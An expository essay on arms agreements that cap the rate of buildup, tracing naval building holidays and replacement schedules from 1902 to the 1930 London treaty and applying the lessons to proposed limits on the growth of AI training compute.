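# Arms control that limits the rate of buildup: from naval treaties to AI

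## Limits on stocks, limits on rates, and why the difference matters

In arms control agreements, rival states restrict the weapons they hold, build, test or deploy. The familiar kind limits how many weapons, such as battleships or missiles, each side may keep. Some agreements also restrict the pace of building. The parties may promise, for instance, to start no new ships for ten years, or to replace an old ship only when it reaches a set age. Naval powers wrote such limits between 1902 and 1939, and governments have argued over similar limits on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. AI developers have taken up the idea more recently. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by OpenAI, raised the possibility that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows.

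### The basic terms

A *stock limit* is a ceiling on what a party may hold at a given time. SALT I and SALT II, the US-Soviet agreements of the 1970s, capped the number of vehicles that could carry long-range nuclear weapons, according to a US Department of Defense history. A *rate limit* is a ceiling on how much a party may add, or how fast it may grow, in a given period. An example would be a rule that lets each navy begin one battleship a year. A *ratio* is the agreed proportion between the parties' holdings, such as the 5:5:3 ratio in battleships that the United States, Britain and Japan accepted in 1922.

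Rate limits come in several forms. In a *building holiday*, which is a rate limit of zero, the parties begin no new units of a weapon for an agreed period. Winston Churchill repeatedly proposed one to Germany for warships between 1912 and 1914, as the political scientist Samuel Huntington recounts in *Arms Races* (1958). A *moving ceiling* rises by a set amount or percentage each year. For example, a ceiling that rises by 10% a year might allow 100 missiles this year, 110 next year and 121 the year after.

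*Lock-in* happens when a limit on further growth freezes an existing inequality. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the Soviet Union rejected a 1964 American proposal to freeze long-range nuclear forces because it would have locked in Soviet inferiority. *Breakout* is a fast buildup by a party that has left or broken an agreement. For example, a state might stockpile missiles while an agreement bans their deployment, then quit and field them within weeks.

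Most real agreements limit both stocks and rates. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), the tonnage ratios are stock limits, while the ten-year building holiday and the rules on replacing old ships are rate limits. The replacement rules form a *replacement schedule*, which matters because weapons wear out. A navy that may keep 15 battleships, each good for 20 years, has to build an average of three every four years to maintain that number. The stock limit therefore also fixes the navy's long-run rate of building, while the replacement schedule determines whether it spreads the work evenly or does it all in one rush.

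### Two meanings of "the same rate"

Suppose two rivals hold 100 and 60 units of some weapon and agree to expand their stockpiles at the same rate for ten years. They could mean adding the same number of units each year or the same percentage.

| | Stronger side | Weaker side | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 40 |
| After ten years, each adding 10 units a year | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 40 |
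| After ten years, each growing 10% a year | 259 | 156 | 0.60 | 104 |
| After a ten-year building holiday | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 40 |

If both sides add 10 a year, the gap stays at 40 but matters less over time, because the ratio after *t* years is (60 + 10*t*) / (100 + 10*t*), which slowly approaches 1. If both sides grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same and the gap is multiplied by the same factor as the holdings each year. Both rules are "the same for both sides", but a weaker party makes a serious mistake if it signs up for one and gets the other.

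The number that should worry that party depends on how it judges its own strength. Huntington thought states in an arms race normally set ratio-goals, such as parity with the rival or a fleet 50 percent larger. For most of the century before 1841, the French navy stayed at about two-thirds the size of the British one, and both governments could accept that. A state that thinks in ratios will see equal percentage increases as neutral and equal additions as favoring the weaker side. If a state instead fears the number of surplus weapons its rival could send against it, it will look at the last column.

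The holiday preserves both the ratio and the gap, but it is neutral only if neither side was about to gain on the other. If the weaker side could have built 15 units a year to the stronger side's 10, it would have caught up in eight years, and a ten-year holiday would prevent that.

### Arguments for and against limiting growth

A limit on growth requires less of the parties at signing than a cut does, because they give up weapons they do not have yet instead of scrapping ships or missiles. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s drew on this advantage. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and then negotiate cuts.

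Forsberg was mostly concerned with the future. The campaign held that the two arsenals were roughly equal, but the next generation of missiles would threaten the forces each side relied on to retaliate. In a crisis, that would pressure leaders to fire first. A cap on numbers alone would have let both sides replace old missiles with the new ones.

A freeze is also attractive because it gives diplomats time to negotiate cuts while neither side adds to its arsenal. But it provides that time only once it takes effect. The National Academies report that critics of the proposed freeze expected years of argument over definitions and permitted repairs, while both sides kept building.

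Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, doubted that anything short of a full stop could work. In his address opening the 1921 Washington conference, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he argued that "one program inevitably leads to another" and that nobody could regulate a competition still in progress. On that view, a building holiday might work, but a ceiling that rises over time would have very little chance. His objection matters for AI because several proposals aim at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities without stopping it.

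Huntington came close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that an arms race is most dangerous at its start, when one side's surge threatens to overturn the balance. If both sides then settle into regular increases, each comes to expect the other's, and this predictability steadies relations. Huntington listed thirteen races since 1840, and editors' notes in a 1987 reprint give each race's length and outcome. The five that ended in war lasted about five years on average, and the five that petered out lasted about twenty. This is weak support for Huntington's argument because war cuts a race short, so races that ended in war would tend to be shorter even if steady building had no calming effect. The mechanism is still plausible, and a moving ceiling would provide the predictability it depends on.

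The objection governments raise most readily is that a freeze would lock in the other side's lead. The Soviet Union made this objection in 1964, and the United States made it in 1982, when President Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because the Soviet Union had, in his words, a "definite margin of superiority". A year later the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations. The two governments had switched positions as their views of who was ahead changed. Who was ahead was itself disputed, since the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles and the United States had more warheads, a balance that freeze supporters called parity.

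Huntington treats most disarmament proposals as moves in the arms race. In 1936 the United States could easily agree to start no new 10,000-ton cruisers for six years, because it already had under way every such cruiser that an earlier treaty allowed it. In 1899 Russia, which had the largest army in Europe, proposed that nobody raise military budgets for five years. But Huntington also traces the Russian peace initiative to the state's troubled finances, so an offer to stop may come from a party that is ahead, one that cannot afford to go on, or one in both positions.

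A limit can also fail through *substitution*, the shift of effort from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. Freeze supporters used this to argue for covering everything. Under a partial freeze, they said, the race would continue or even speed up in the permitted weapons. Their critics found the same weakness in a comprehensive freeze. It did not limit ordinary air defences or anti-submarine forces, so Soviet defences could keep improving against American bombers that had to stay as they were, and those bombers could lose much of their value without either side building more of them.

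If weapons factories survive an agreement, a party can break out quickly, but if they decay, the parties may be unable to maintain the weapons they are entitled to keep. The freeze campaign proposed to ban production as well as deployment, so that nobody could stockpile weapons while waiting for the agreement to collapse. It also had to allow for upkeep, and every such allowance preserves a little of the capacity to build. Supporters pointed out that B-52 bombers delivered in the early 1960s could fly for decades on replacement parts, but conceded that making those parts might require new production lines. Thermonuclear warheads contain tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years, so some reactors would have to keep running to replace it.

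### Training compute and its growth

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output improves. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Counting them requires rules about what to include. Under the definition in the essay Keep the Future Human, the total for a small model that learned from a larger model's output includes the larger model's training compute as well as its own.

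Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year. Researchers often express such rates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and a ceiling of 0.2 would permit growth of about 1.6× a year. Across AI models since 2010, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year, mostly because of higher spending.

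Compute is only an input, and *algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of it. If efficiency doubles in a year, a developer can use the same compute to train a model that would have needed twice as much the year before. Compute and capability can also grow at different rates in practice. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in steps before answering). Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in training compute, so a limit on compute growth might not have covered the change. A limit on capability would need a different measure, such as perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

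AI used for AI research is another source of growth. By mid-August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI were doing 3.1 working days for every human working day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Before June the figure had been below one. People still set the research priorities, Fortune (2026) reported, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Running agents takes computing power, but much of it is not training compute, so a limit on training alone would encourage labs to use more agents instead.

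### Why holdings count for less when a quantity multiplies

If a stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the latest year's additions make up 1 − 1/*g* of the total. At 10 percent growth, that share is 9 percent, so nearly everything a party owns was built in earlier years. At 5× growth, it is 80 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year. As long as that pace holds, chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold.

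Faster growth shortens the time by which the stronger side leads. In the example of rivals with 100 and 60 units, a weaker side growing 10 percent a year needs a little over five years to reach the 100 units the stronger side had at signing. If it grows fivefold a year, it needs less than four months. At such fast rates, small differences in the permitted rate soon outweigh the starting position. If the weaker side grows fivefold a year and the stronger side fourfold, they are level in a little over two years.

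Holdings can also lose value when a new weapon makes them obsolete. Britain had 63 battleships of the older type to Germany's 26 when it introduced the Dreadnought, a heavily gunned ship that outclassed them all. By 1908 Britain had authorized twelve Dreadnoughts and Germany nine. Huntington compared this kind of race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. Britain's old fleet had lost much of its value, but the Germans never got beyond 64 percent of British strength in the new ships, because Britain still had the capacity to outbuild them and did so.

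The closest AI equivalent of a shipyard is the data centre. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, but a limit on training alone would leave existing ones running, and Epoch AI notes that a large part of the world's AI compute is not being used by the top frontier labs. A party that broke a training limit could therefore begin a much larger training run on existing machines, whereas a navy that broke its limit would first have to build the ships.

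A fixed cap on training compute restricts nobody until the largest training runs reach it, and then it allows no further growth. Fast growth shortens the time before the cap takes effect. *Keep the Future Human* gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of such a cap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is half the cap. A developer starting from there whose training compute grows 5× a year would reach the cap in about five months.

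A ceiling that rises each year can restrict growth from the first year, but only if it rises more slowly than developers would have grown anyway. A limit of 3× a year would severely restrict developers on a 5× trend but wouldn't affect them if the trend had slowed to 2.5×. Growth may slow even without a limit. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their useful maximum of about nine months around 2027. As the top labs take up more of the world's chips, their growth will also depend more closely on total chip production.

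## How naval treaties stopped new building

### The Argentine-Chilean pact of 1902

Argentina and Chile, which built no large warships themselves, agreed the first naval limit of the twentieth century. They disputed their border in the Andes, and in the 1890s each bought warships from European yards to keep up with the other. Buying abroad made the race quick. Bóveda, a lawyer who has traced Argentina's purchases, says the former president Julio Roca apparently talked the Italian government into selling the Garibaldi, a 6,800-ton armoured cruiser already well advanced in construction. Argentina signed the contract for a sister ship in April 1896. By the end of that year its public finances were so poor that the race might have ended without any treaty.

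Britain persuaded Argentina and Chile to negotiate, and they signed four treaties, according to the encyclopedia article *May Pacts (1902)*. In the naval convention, dated 28 May 1902, both sides gave up the warships they had under construction and agreed to bring their fleets into balance within a year. For five years, each country also had to give the other 18 months' notice before enlarging its navy. These limits did not apply to coastal fortifications, or to submarines and other craft meant only for harbour defence.

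The notice rule removed the advantage of moving first without limiting the size of either fleet. A government might gain a lead within months by buying a nearly finished cruiser, but 18 months' notice gave its rival time to order a matching ship.

The pact stopped the Chilean and Argentine navies from growing, but the ships they gave up went to two other navies. The Royal Navy bought Chile's two battleships in December 1903, partly to keep Russia from getting them. Japan bought Argentina's two armoured cruisers a few weeks before it went to war with Russia, and used both in that war.

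Brazil, which had not signed the agreement, had fallen behind both neighbours. It adopted a battleship programme in 1904 and revised it two years later to build ships of the new Dreadnought type. A British yard formally began building the first of them in April 1907, a month before the five-year notice period ran out. Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910, and Chile began ordering its own in 1911. Argentina and Chile had held off new building because their treasuries were empty and their border was settled, as well as because of the naval clauses. None of these conditions restrained Brazil, which had money to spend.

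### Slowing the tempo, 1909 to 1912

Germany set its naval building program by law, which made the rate of building an obvious thing to bargain over. A law of 1898 fixed the size of the fleet and required each battleship to be replaced automatically after 25 years. A second law, in 1900, raised the authorized fleet to 38 battleships, according to *The Genesis of the War* (1923), a memoir by Asquith, Britain's prime minister from 1908 to 1916. An amendment in 1908 cut the replacement age to 20 years.

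That amendment added no battleships to the authorized fleet, but it raised the long-run rate of building by a quarter, from 1.5 battleships a year (38 divided by 25) to 1.9 (38 divided by 20). The immediate effect was larger because several old ships came due for replacement at once. Germany's programme rose to four capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) a year.

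Britain announced in 1906 that it would cut its battleship building by 25 percent, and Asquith presents Germany's 1908 law as a response to that restraint. But he was defending his own record. Another explanation is that Britain's Dreadnought had just made older ships obsolete, which gave Germany good reason to replace them early whether or not Britain built fewer ships.

British trust in the German timetable then collapsed. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule, and that materials for ships due to be started in April 1909 were already being gathered in November 1908. Britain started eight capital ships in 1909. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, later denied that Germany had sped up its building. He told a British correspondent that if a ship had been laid down slightly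 early, it was to keep work in the yards steady. Even by his account, a government could quietly get ahead of its schedule for laying down ships.

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became German chancellor in July 1909, opened talks with the British ambassador later that year. He would not reduce the total number of ships fixed by the navy law, but he offered to slow the *tempo*, the number begun each year. The British saw little value in this because they would face the same German fleet a few years later and would only postpone the expense. In return, Germany also wanted a political agreement, including a British promise of neutrality in a continental war, and wanted it settled before any naval agreement.

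A delay was still useful. Winston Churchill, who became First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister) in 1911, argued that a battleship begins to go out of date on the day its design is fixed. A navy that builds later therefore builds better ships, and governments that postpone a race have more time to settle the quarrel behind it. But by 1911 there was little room to negotiate a slower pace, because German building was already due to fall from four capital ships a year to two.

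The last attempt came in February 1912, when Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin. Germany was preparing a further law that would add three battleships, and it offered to start them in 1913, 1916 and 1919 instead of 1912, 1914 and 1916. When the British studied the draft, they found that the extra ships mattered less than the crews. Germany would keep a third squadron of eight battleships fully manned all year, and Asquith quotes Churchill's estimate that nearly four-fifths of the German navy would be ready for war at any moment. Delaying the three new ships would not have reduced that readiness. The talks then failed over the neutrality promise, and the law passed in June.

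### Churchill's naval holiday

Churchill tried an alternative to negotiation in March 1912 by telling Parliament how many ships Britain would build for each German programme he thought likely (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, 1912). If Germany kept to two capital ships a year for six years, Britain would lay down four and three in alternate years, or 21 ships to Germany's 12. If Germany added two ships to its programme, Britain would add four, and if it added three, Britain would add six.

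The same rule applied if Germany built less. Churchill expected Germany to begin three ships in 1913 and Britain five. If Germany skipped that year, Britain would skip it too, and Germany would save £6 million to £7 million. He wanted a building holiday that each side could keep by watching the other, without a treaty.

Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913. In March he asked why all nations should not go twelve months without starting a capital ship. In October he gave more exact terms in a Manchester speech, much of which the New Zealand newspaper *Press* printed under the heading *The "Naval Holiday"*. Germany would postpone two ships for twelve months and Britain four. Over three years, this would save Germany nearly £6 million and Britain nearly £12 million. The promise was weaker than the one of 1912, when Churchill had spoken of cancelling the year's ships altogether. Postponed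 ships would still be built, so the delay would leave fewer ships only if all later ones were also put back a year.

Churchill's contemporaries disagreed about whether he meant it. Lord Esher, an influential adviser on defence, thought he was playing to the radicals in his Liberal Party, who hated the naval estimates. The German ambassador reported that Churchill was entirely serious. The historian John Maurer (2014), who quotes both men, thinks Churchill wanted to end the race and also needed his party's votes for the ships he would build if it continued.

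German leaders regarded the plan as a way to stop their fleet from growing while it was still behind. But a holiday would not have put it further behind. Britain was aiming for 16 dreadnoughts to Germany's 10, and in 1913 it would have skipped five ships to Germany's three, which is almost the same proportion. Churchill had also said that navies at war should be compared by subtracting one from the other. By that measure a holiday would have favoured Germany, because Britain's lead would have been two ships smaller than if both had built.

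The Spectator (1914) reported that in February 1914 Tirpitz told a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that the 16 to 10 ratio was still acceptable but a holiday year was not feasible. His reasons were partly domestic. The navy law spared him from having to win the argument for battleships again each year, and Maurer shows that he feared a holiday would give his opponents in the Reichstag an opening. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the Reichstag's largest party in 1912.

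The Germans had a better argument about idle shipyards. The Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reports that in March 1913 German newspapers claimed the real purpose of a holiday was to let British yards catch up on late work, while German yards that were short of orders would have to close. Churchill's own speech that week supports the first half of the charge. In Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he describes "extreme congestion in the shipyards" and attributes about £1 million of the year's increase in naval spending to overdue shipbuilding. He later answered that ships already begun would keep every country's yards busy through a one-year pause. That was a fair point about yards with full order books, but yards short of orders would have lost the work they needed to survive, so the same holiday would have hurt Germany's yards much more than Britain's.

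Other countries' navies were a further obstacle. France and Russia were allies, and Tirpitz complained that together they spent far more than Germany on new warships. Churchill conceded in Manchester that neither Britain nor Germany could stop building for a year unless others did too. He hoped for a chain reaction among governments that had not been asked to take part, in which an Austrian pause would ease the pressure on Italy, an Italian and Austrian pause would ease it on France and Britain, and the effect would eventually reach the United States and Japan.

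Churchill's October offer also excluded any ships that Canada might provide and any that new developments in the Mediterranean might require. The German professor Hans Delbrück had already attacked this kind of accounting in a dispatch from Berlin headed *The Naval Holiday*. He argued that Germany might have gone from three battleships a year to two if Britain had gone from five to three, but that Britain should not be allowed to count ships from its dominions and make a "fictitious offer".

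The three proposals failed. In February 1914, when asked whether Germany had slowed down since 1912, Churchill told Parliament there had been "no retardation or reduction" (Hansard, 1914).

### The Washington Treaty, clause by clause

The First World War removed the German fleet and left three large navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, competing to build more warships. All three countries attended the Washington conference, so Hughes's proposal did not depend, as Churchill's had, on a pause by some countries leading others to pause. The treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, also covered France and Italy.

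The Washington Naval Treaty first stopped the building of ships already on order. The parties agreed to "abandon their respective capital ship building programs", as printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922). The treaty lists the capital ships each navy could keep (18 for the United States, 22 for the British Empire and 10 for Japan), and those three powers had to dispose of all their others, whether finished or under construction. It defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches.

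The treaty also limited what could replace those ships as they wore out. Article IV set the total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Many accounts give 500,000 tons for the first two, which was the figure in Hughes's opening proposal. That proposal gave Japan 300,000, and the delegates raised all three figures by 5 percent during the negotiations.

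In the text His Majesty's Stationery Office printed in 1924, the ships the United States could keep at the start total 500,650 tons. The United States was then to finish two more battleships of 32,600 tons each and scrap two old ones of 20,000 tons each, which would bring the total to 525,850 tons.

With a few exceptions, no party could begin building a capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. Britain could build two new ships immediately, provided it scrapped four old ones when the new ones were finished. France and Italy, whose fleets were older, could each begin 35,000 tons of new ships in 1927 and the same again in 1929. Any party could immediately replace a ship lost by accident.

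After the holiday, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion. It could lay the new ship's keel no earlier than year 17, which left three years for construction before the old ship retired. The treaty includes a table for each country that lists, year by year, how many ships it could begin and which old ones it had to scrap. Germany had raised its building rate in 1908 by deciding to replace its ships sooner, which no party to the Washington Treaty could do without the others' consent.

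No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A cap on total tonnage alone would have let a navy put its whole allowance into a few very large ships that outclassed all others. The six largest battleships the United States was giving up were designed at about 43,000 tons. When modernizing an old ship, a party could add up to 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, but with minor exceptions it could not fit bigger guns or thicker side armour.

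The treaty also barred its parties from selling or giving away a warship that a foreign navy might then use, which is how the Chilean and Argentine ships had gone to other navies in 1903. Shipyards in the five countries could not build vessels for outsiders that exceeded the treaty's size limits.

Each party had to tell the others promptly which ships it meant to replace, when its government authorized the new ones, and when it laid each keel. It also had to give each new ship's displacement and main dimensions, both at the start and on completion. There was no inspection. The 1902 pact had required notice long before a purchase, but these notices came after a government had made its decisions. Still, the replacement tables made most of those decisions predictable years ahead.

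Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines or Guam, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same rule for its outlying islands and Formosa. The freeze did not cover Hawaii. It also excluded Singapore, because it applied only to British possessions east of 110 degrees east. The parties could repair worn-out equipment in the frozen areas but could not enlarge dockyards or coastal defences. A battle fleet far from a well-equipped base loses much of its strength, so this clause affected the balance between the navies almost as much as the tonnage limits did.

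### The building rate these rules imply

If ships are replaced after 20 years, a total of 525,000 tons implies an average of 26,250 tons of new ships a year, or three quarters of one 35,000-ton battleship. The same calculation applies to the other totals, each of which is also an exact multiple of 35,000 tons.

| | Replacement total (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons | Tons a year | Average time between new ships |
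|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 26,250 | 16 months |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 26,250 | 16 months |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 15,750 | 27 months |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 8,750 | 4 years |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 8,750 | 4 years |

These rates were a small fraction of what the powers had planned. In 1916 Congress approved sixteen capital ships in a three-year programme, more than five a year. Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, none more than eight years old, which meant building two new ships a year indefinitely. The treaty cut Japan's rate to fewer than one every two years.

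The schedule was much less even than the averages suggest. The replacement table for the United States lists no keels before 1931 and then fifteen in nine years, or 1.7 a year, more than double the long-run average. The next keel would not have been due until the early 1950s, when the ships completed in 1934 reached the age of 17. The average over the twenty years from 1931 is exactly 0.75 a year, but a shipyard would have had nine years of rush between two long gaps. The drafters could have smoothed this out by letting navies replace some ships early, but that would have shortened the building holiday.

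Under the schedule, the three fleets would also have reached the 5:5:3 ratio only when the last old ships left service, around 1942. The ships Japan kept in 1922 totaled 301,320 tons, about 57 percent of the American total once two unfinished American battleships joined the fleet. Britain's total, including its two new ships, was 558,950 tons, about 34,000 above its eventual limit.

### How Hughes got agreement

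Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships totalling 845,740 tons, which almost nobody in the hall expected. Fifteen of them were new vessels on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. He then read out the British and Japanese ships that should also be scrapped. The three lists totalled 66 ships and nearly 1.9 million tons.

The principle was to stop building at once and set each side's share by its existing strength, with some credit for ships partly built. This suited the Americans because their 1916 programme was far enough along to count in the ratio. Finishing it would have given them the most powerful battle fleet in the world, but Congress was losing interest in paying for it. Hughes was trading away ships that might never have been finished, but Britain and Japan could not rely on Congress to cancel them.

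Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. A 70 percent ratio would give the United States an advantage of 1.43 to 1, just short of that threshold, while a 60 percent ratio would give it 1.67 to 1. On the final tonnage figures, the difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships.

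Hughes knew how far Japan would compromise because a codebreaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. Yardley revealed this in his 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They were to try for 65 percent and, if they had to accept 60, obtain a guarantee that Pacific defences would stay as they were. Hughes therefore had good reason to hold out for 60.

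The telegrams probably mattered less than Yardley thought, because Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, had his own reasons to settle. He explained them in a message he dictated in Washington that December. Japan could not fight a modern war without money, and the only country able to lend it enough was the United States, which was also its only likely enemy. A war with America was therefore out of the question. An unlimited arms race was little better, since the Americans could outbuild Japan and leave it with much less than 60 percent of their naval strength. The navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget.

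Kato obtained the freeze on Pacific bases, which partly made up for the ships Japan had given up by making an American attack harder. He also kept the Mutsu, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping because the Americans considered it unfinished. The Japanese replied that it had entered service with a crew aboard in October, before the conference opened.

The dispute over the Mutsu led to work on four other battleships. Japan kept the ship and gave up the older Settsu. To restore the balance, the United States completed two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. The same bargain produced the increase from 500,000 to 525,000 tons. The United States and Britain would now each have three ships designed with the lessons of the 1916 battle of Jutland in mind, and Japan would have two. This gave Japan two thirds of American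 strength in the newest class until replacements began to arrive in 1934.

The quarrel shows how much the definition of "under construction" can matter. Any limit on new building needs a starting date, which gives governments a reason to rush a nearly finished ship to completion or lie about its progress. Here the delegates reached agreement by raising everyone's allowance, which was possible because the dispute concerned a single vessel and the totals had not yet been fixed.

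### The extension to 1936 and the ships never built

The holiday was due to end in late 1931, just as the Depression was cutting government revenue. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, the five powers agreed not to lay down the replacement battleships scheduled for 1931 to 1936. France and Italy could still use their allowances for 1927 and 1929, which neither had used. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to retire a total of nine older ships, reducing their fleets to 15, 15 and 9 several years ahead of the Washington timetable.

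The two treaties limited building in different ways. At Washington the parties cancelled ships. The scrapping lists include 13 unfinished American ships, four British ones "building or projected", and six Japanese ships under construction or in preparation. These 23 ships would have totalled about 980,000 tons, based on the tonnages in Hughes's opening address and allowing for the ships that Japan and the United States later kept. Japan also dropped eight ships it had planned but not begun, which would have added roughly 360,000 tons, judging from their designs. That makes 31 capital ships and about 1.3 million tons in all.

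Even without a treaty, some of the planned ships would not have been completed. Japan could hardly have afforded its full programme, and Congress might have underfunded the American one. Two American and two Japanese hulls were finished as aircraft carriers. But the building holiday held for almost fifteen years. Between the signing at Washington and the end of 1936, the three largest navies began only two battleships, Britain's Nelson and Rodney, both of which the treaty had authorized.

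At London the parties postponed building new battleships. Under the Washington treaty's replacement tables, the United States and Britain were each to begin ten between 1931 and 1936, and Japan six. At 35,000 tons each, the postponed ships came to 910,000 tons. But the old ships continued to age, and the parties still had the right to replace them. On 1 January 1937, the day after the building holiday ended, Britain laid the keels of two new battleships.

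## Where the building effort went under the naval limits

The building holiday covered only capital ships, and a navy that could no longer order them still had designers, shipyards and rivals. It could build more ships of the types whose numbers the treaty did not limit, improve the capital ships it kept, or prepare to build quickly later. It could also spend less, as the United States did for more than ten years.

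### Cruisers and submarines

Hughes wanted to limit smaller warships too, and Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) describes how that failed. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and France opposed a British attempt to ban submarines. The delegates gave up on totals for these classes and only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. They based those figures on Britain's Hawkins class.

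Navies soon made the treaty's maximum their standard cruiser design. Most earlier cruisers had carried 6-inch guns and weighed far less than 10,000 tons, but no navy wanted its cruisers to face stronger ones that the treaty allowed. The historian Sadao Asada says the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. Costlow (2022) quotes him in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* to argue that limiting one weapon shifts the competition to others.

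The table combines two British counts. Hansard (1925) lists ships begun since the armistice of November 1918, and Hansard's *Naval Armaments* lists those under construction in November 1931.

| | Cruisers begun, 1918–25 | Destroyers begun, 1918–25 | Submarines begun, 1918–25 | Submarines under construction, 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| United States | 10 | 94 | 33 | 3 |
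| Japan | 19 | 54 | 45 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 24 | 23 | 31 |
| Italy | 2 | 21 | 4 | 29 |

Some of the ships in the earlier count predate the treaty, and most of the American destroyers came from wartime orders. Even so, Japan had begun more than two fifths of the cruisers and submarines. Time magazine reported in the 1920s that Britain and Japan were rapidly adding to these classes. The Admiralty's figures support this for Japan but show that Britain had begun only two submarines in more than six years.

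France deliberately shifted its effort from battleships to smaller ships. The historian John Maurer, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), explains that the French government conceded limits on battleships, which it could not afford to build, but refused any limit on smaller ships. It thought cruisers and submarines would keep it ahead of Italy and give it leverage over Britain.

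### The failure at Geneva in 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller warships. France and Italy declined. Britain had conceded equality in battleships but still wanted more cruisers than the United States, because it had longer trade routes to protect. The Americans wanted equality in cruisers too, and they wanted large ones because they had few overseas bases and needed long range.

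The two sides were arguing partly about whether to count tons or ships. The American delegation proposed limiting each country to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers. Even the higher figure would have allowed Britain only about 4,300 tons a ship if spread over 70 ships. A limit on tonnage suited a navy that wanted a few big cruisers, but Britain needed enough ships to be in many places at once.

The conference broke up without agreement. *War at the Peace Table* (Lisio, 2014) describes a serious diplomatic rift, and Hall (1982) places the low point in Anglo-American relations shortly afterwards. The cruiser race then sped up. In November 1928 the British Empire had seven 10,000-ton cruisers in service and six under construction, according to Hansard (1928). The United States had none in service and eight under construction, but the Senate was considering a bill to begin fifteen more within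 three years.

In *Peace and Disarmament*, Fanning (1994) argues that the failed talks helped prepare the agreement reached in London three years later. By then Britain was ready to accept 50 cruisers instead of 70.

### The limits of 1930

The London treaty solved the problem of units by splitting cruisers into two groups based on gun size. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* lists the totals, in tons, for 31 December 1936.

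| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The treaty allowed the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. The United States could also replace any of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Britain had argued for small cruisers at Geneva, but while the number of heavy cruisers was unlimited, it built the largest then allowed. Hansard (1930) shows that it had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918.

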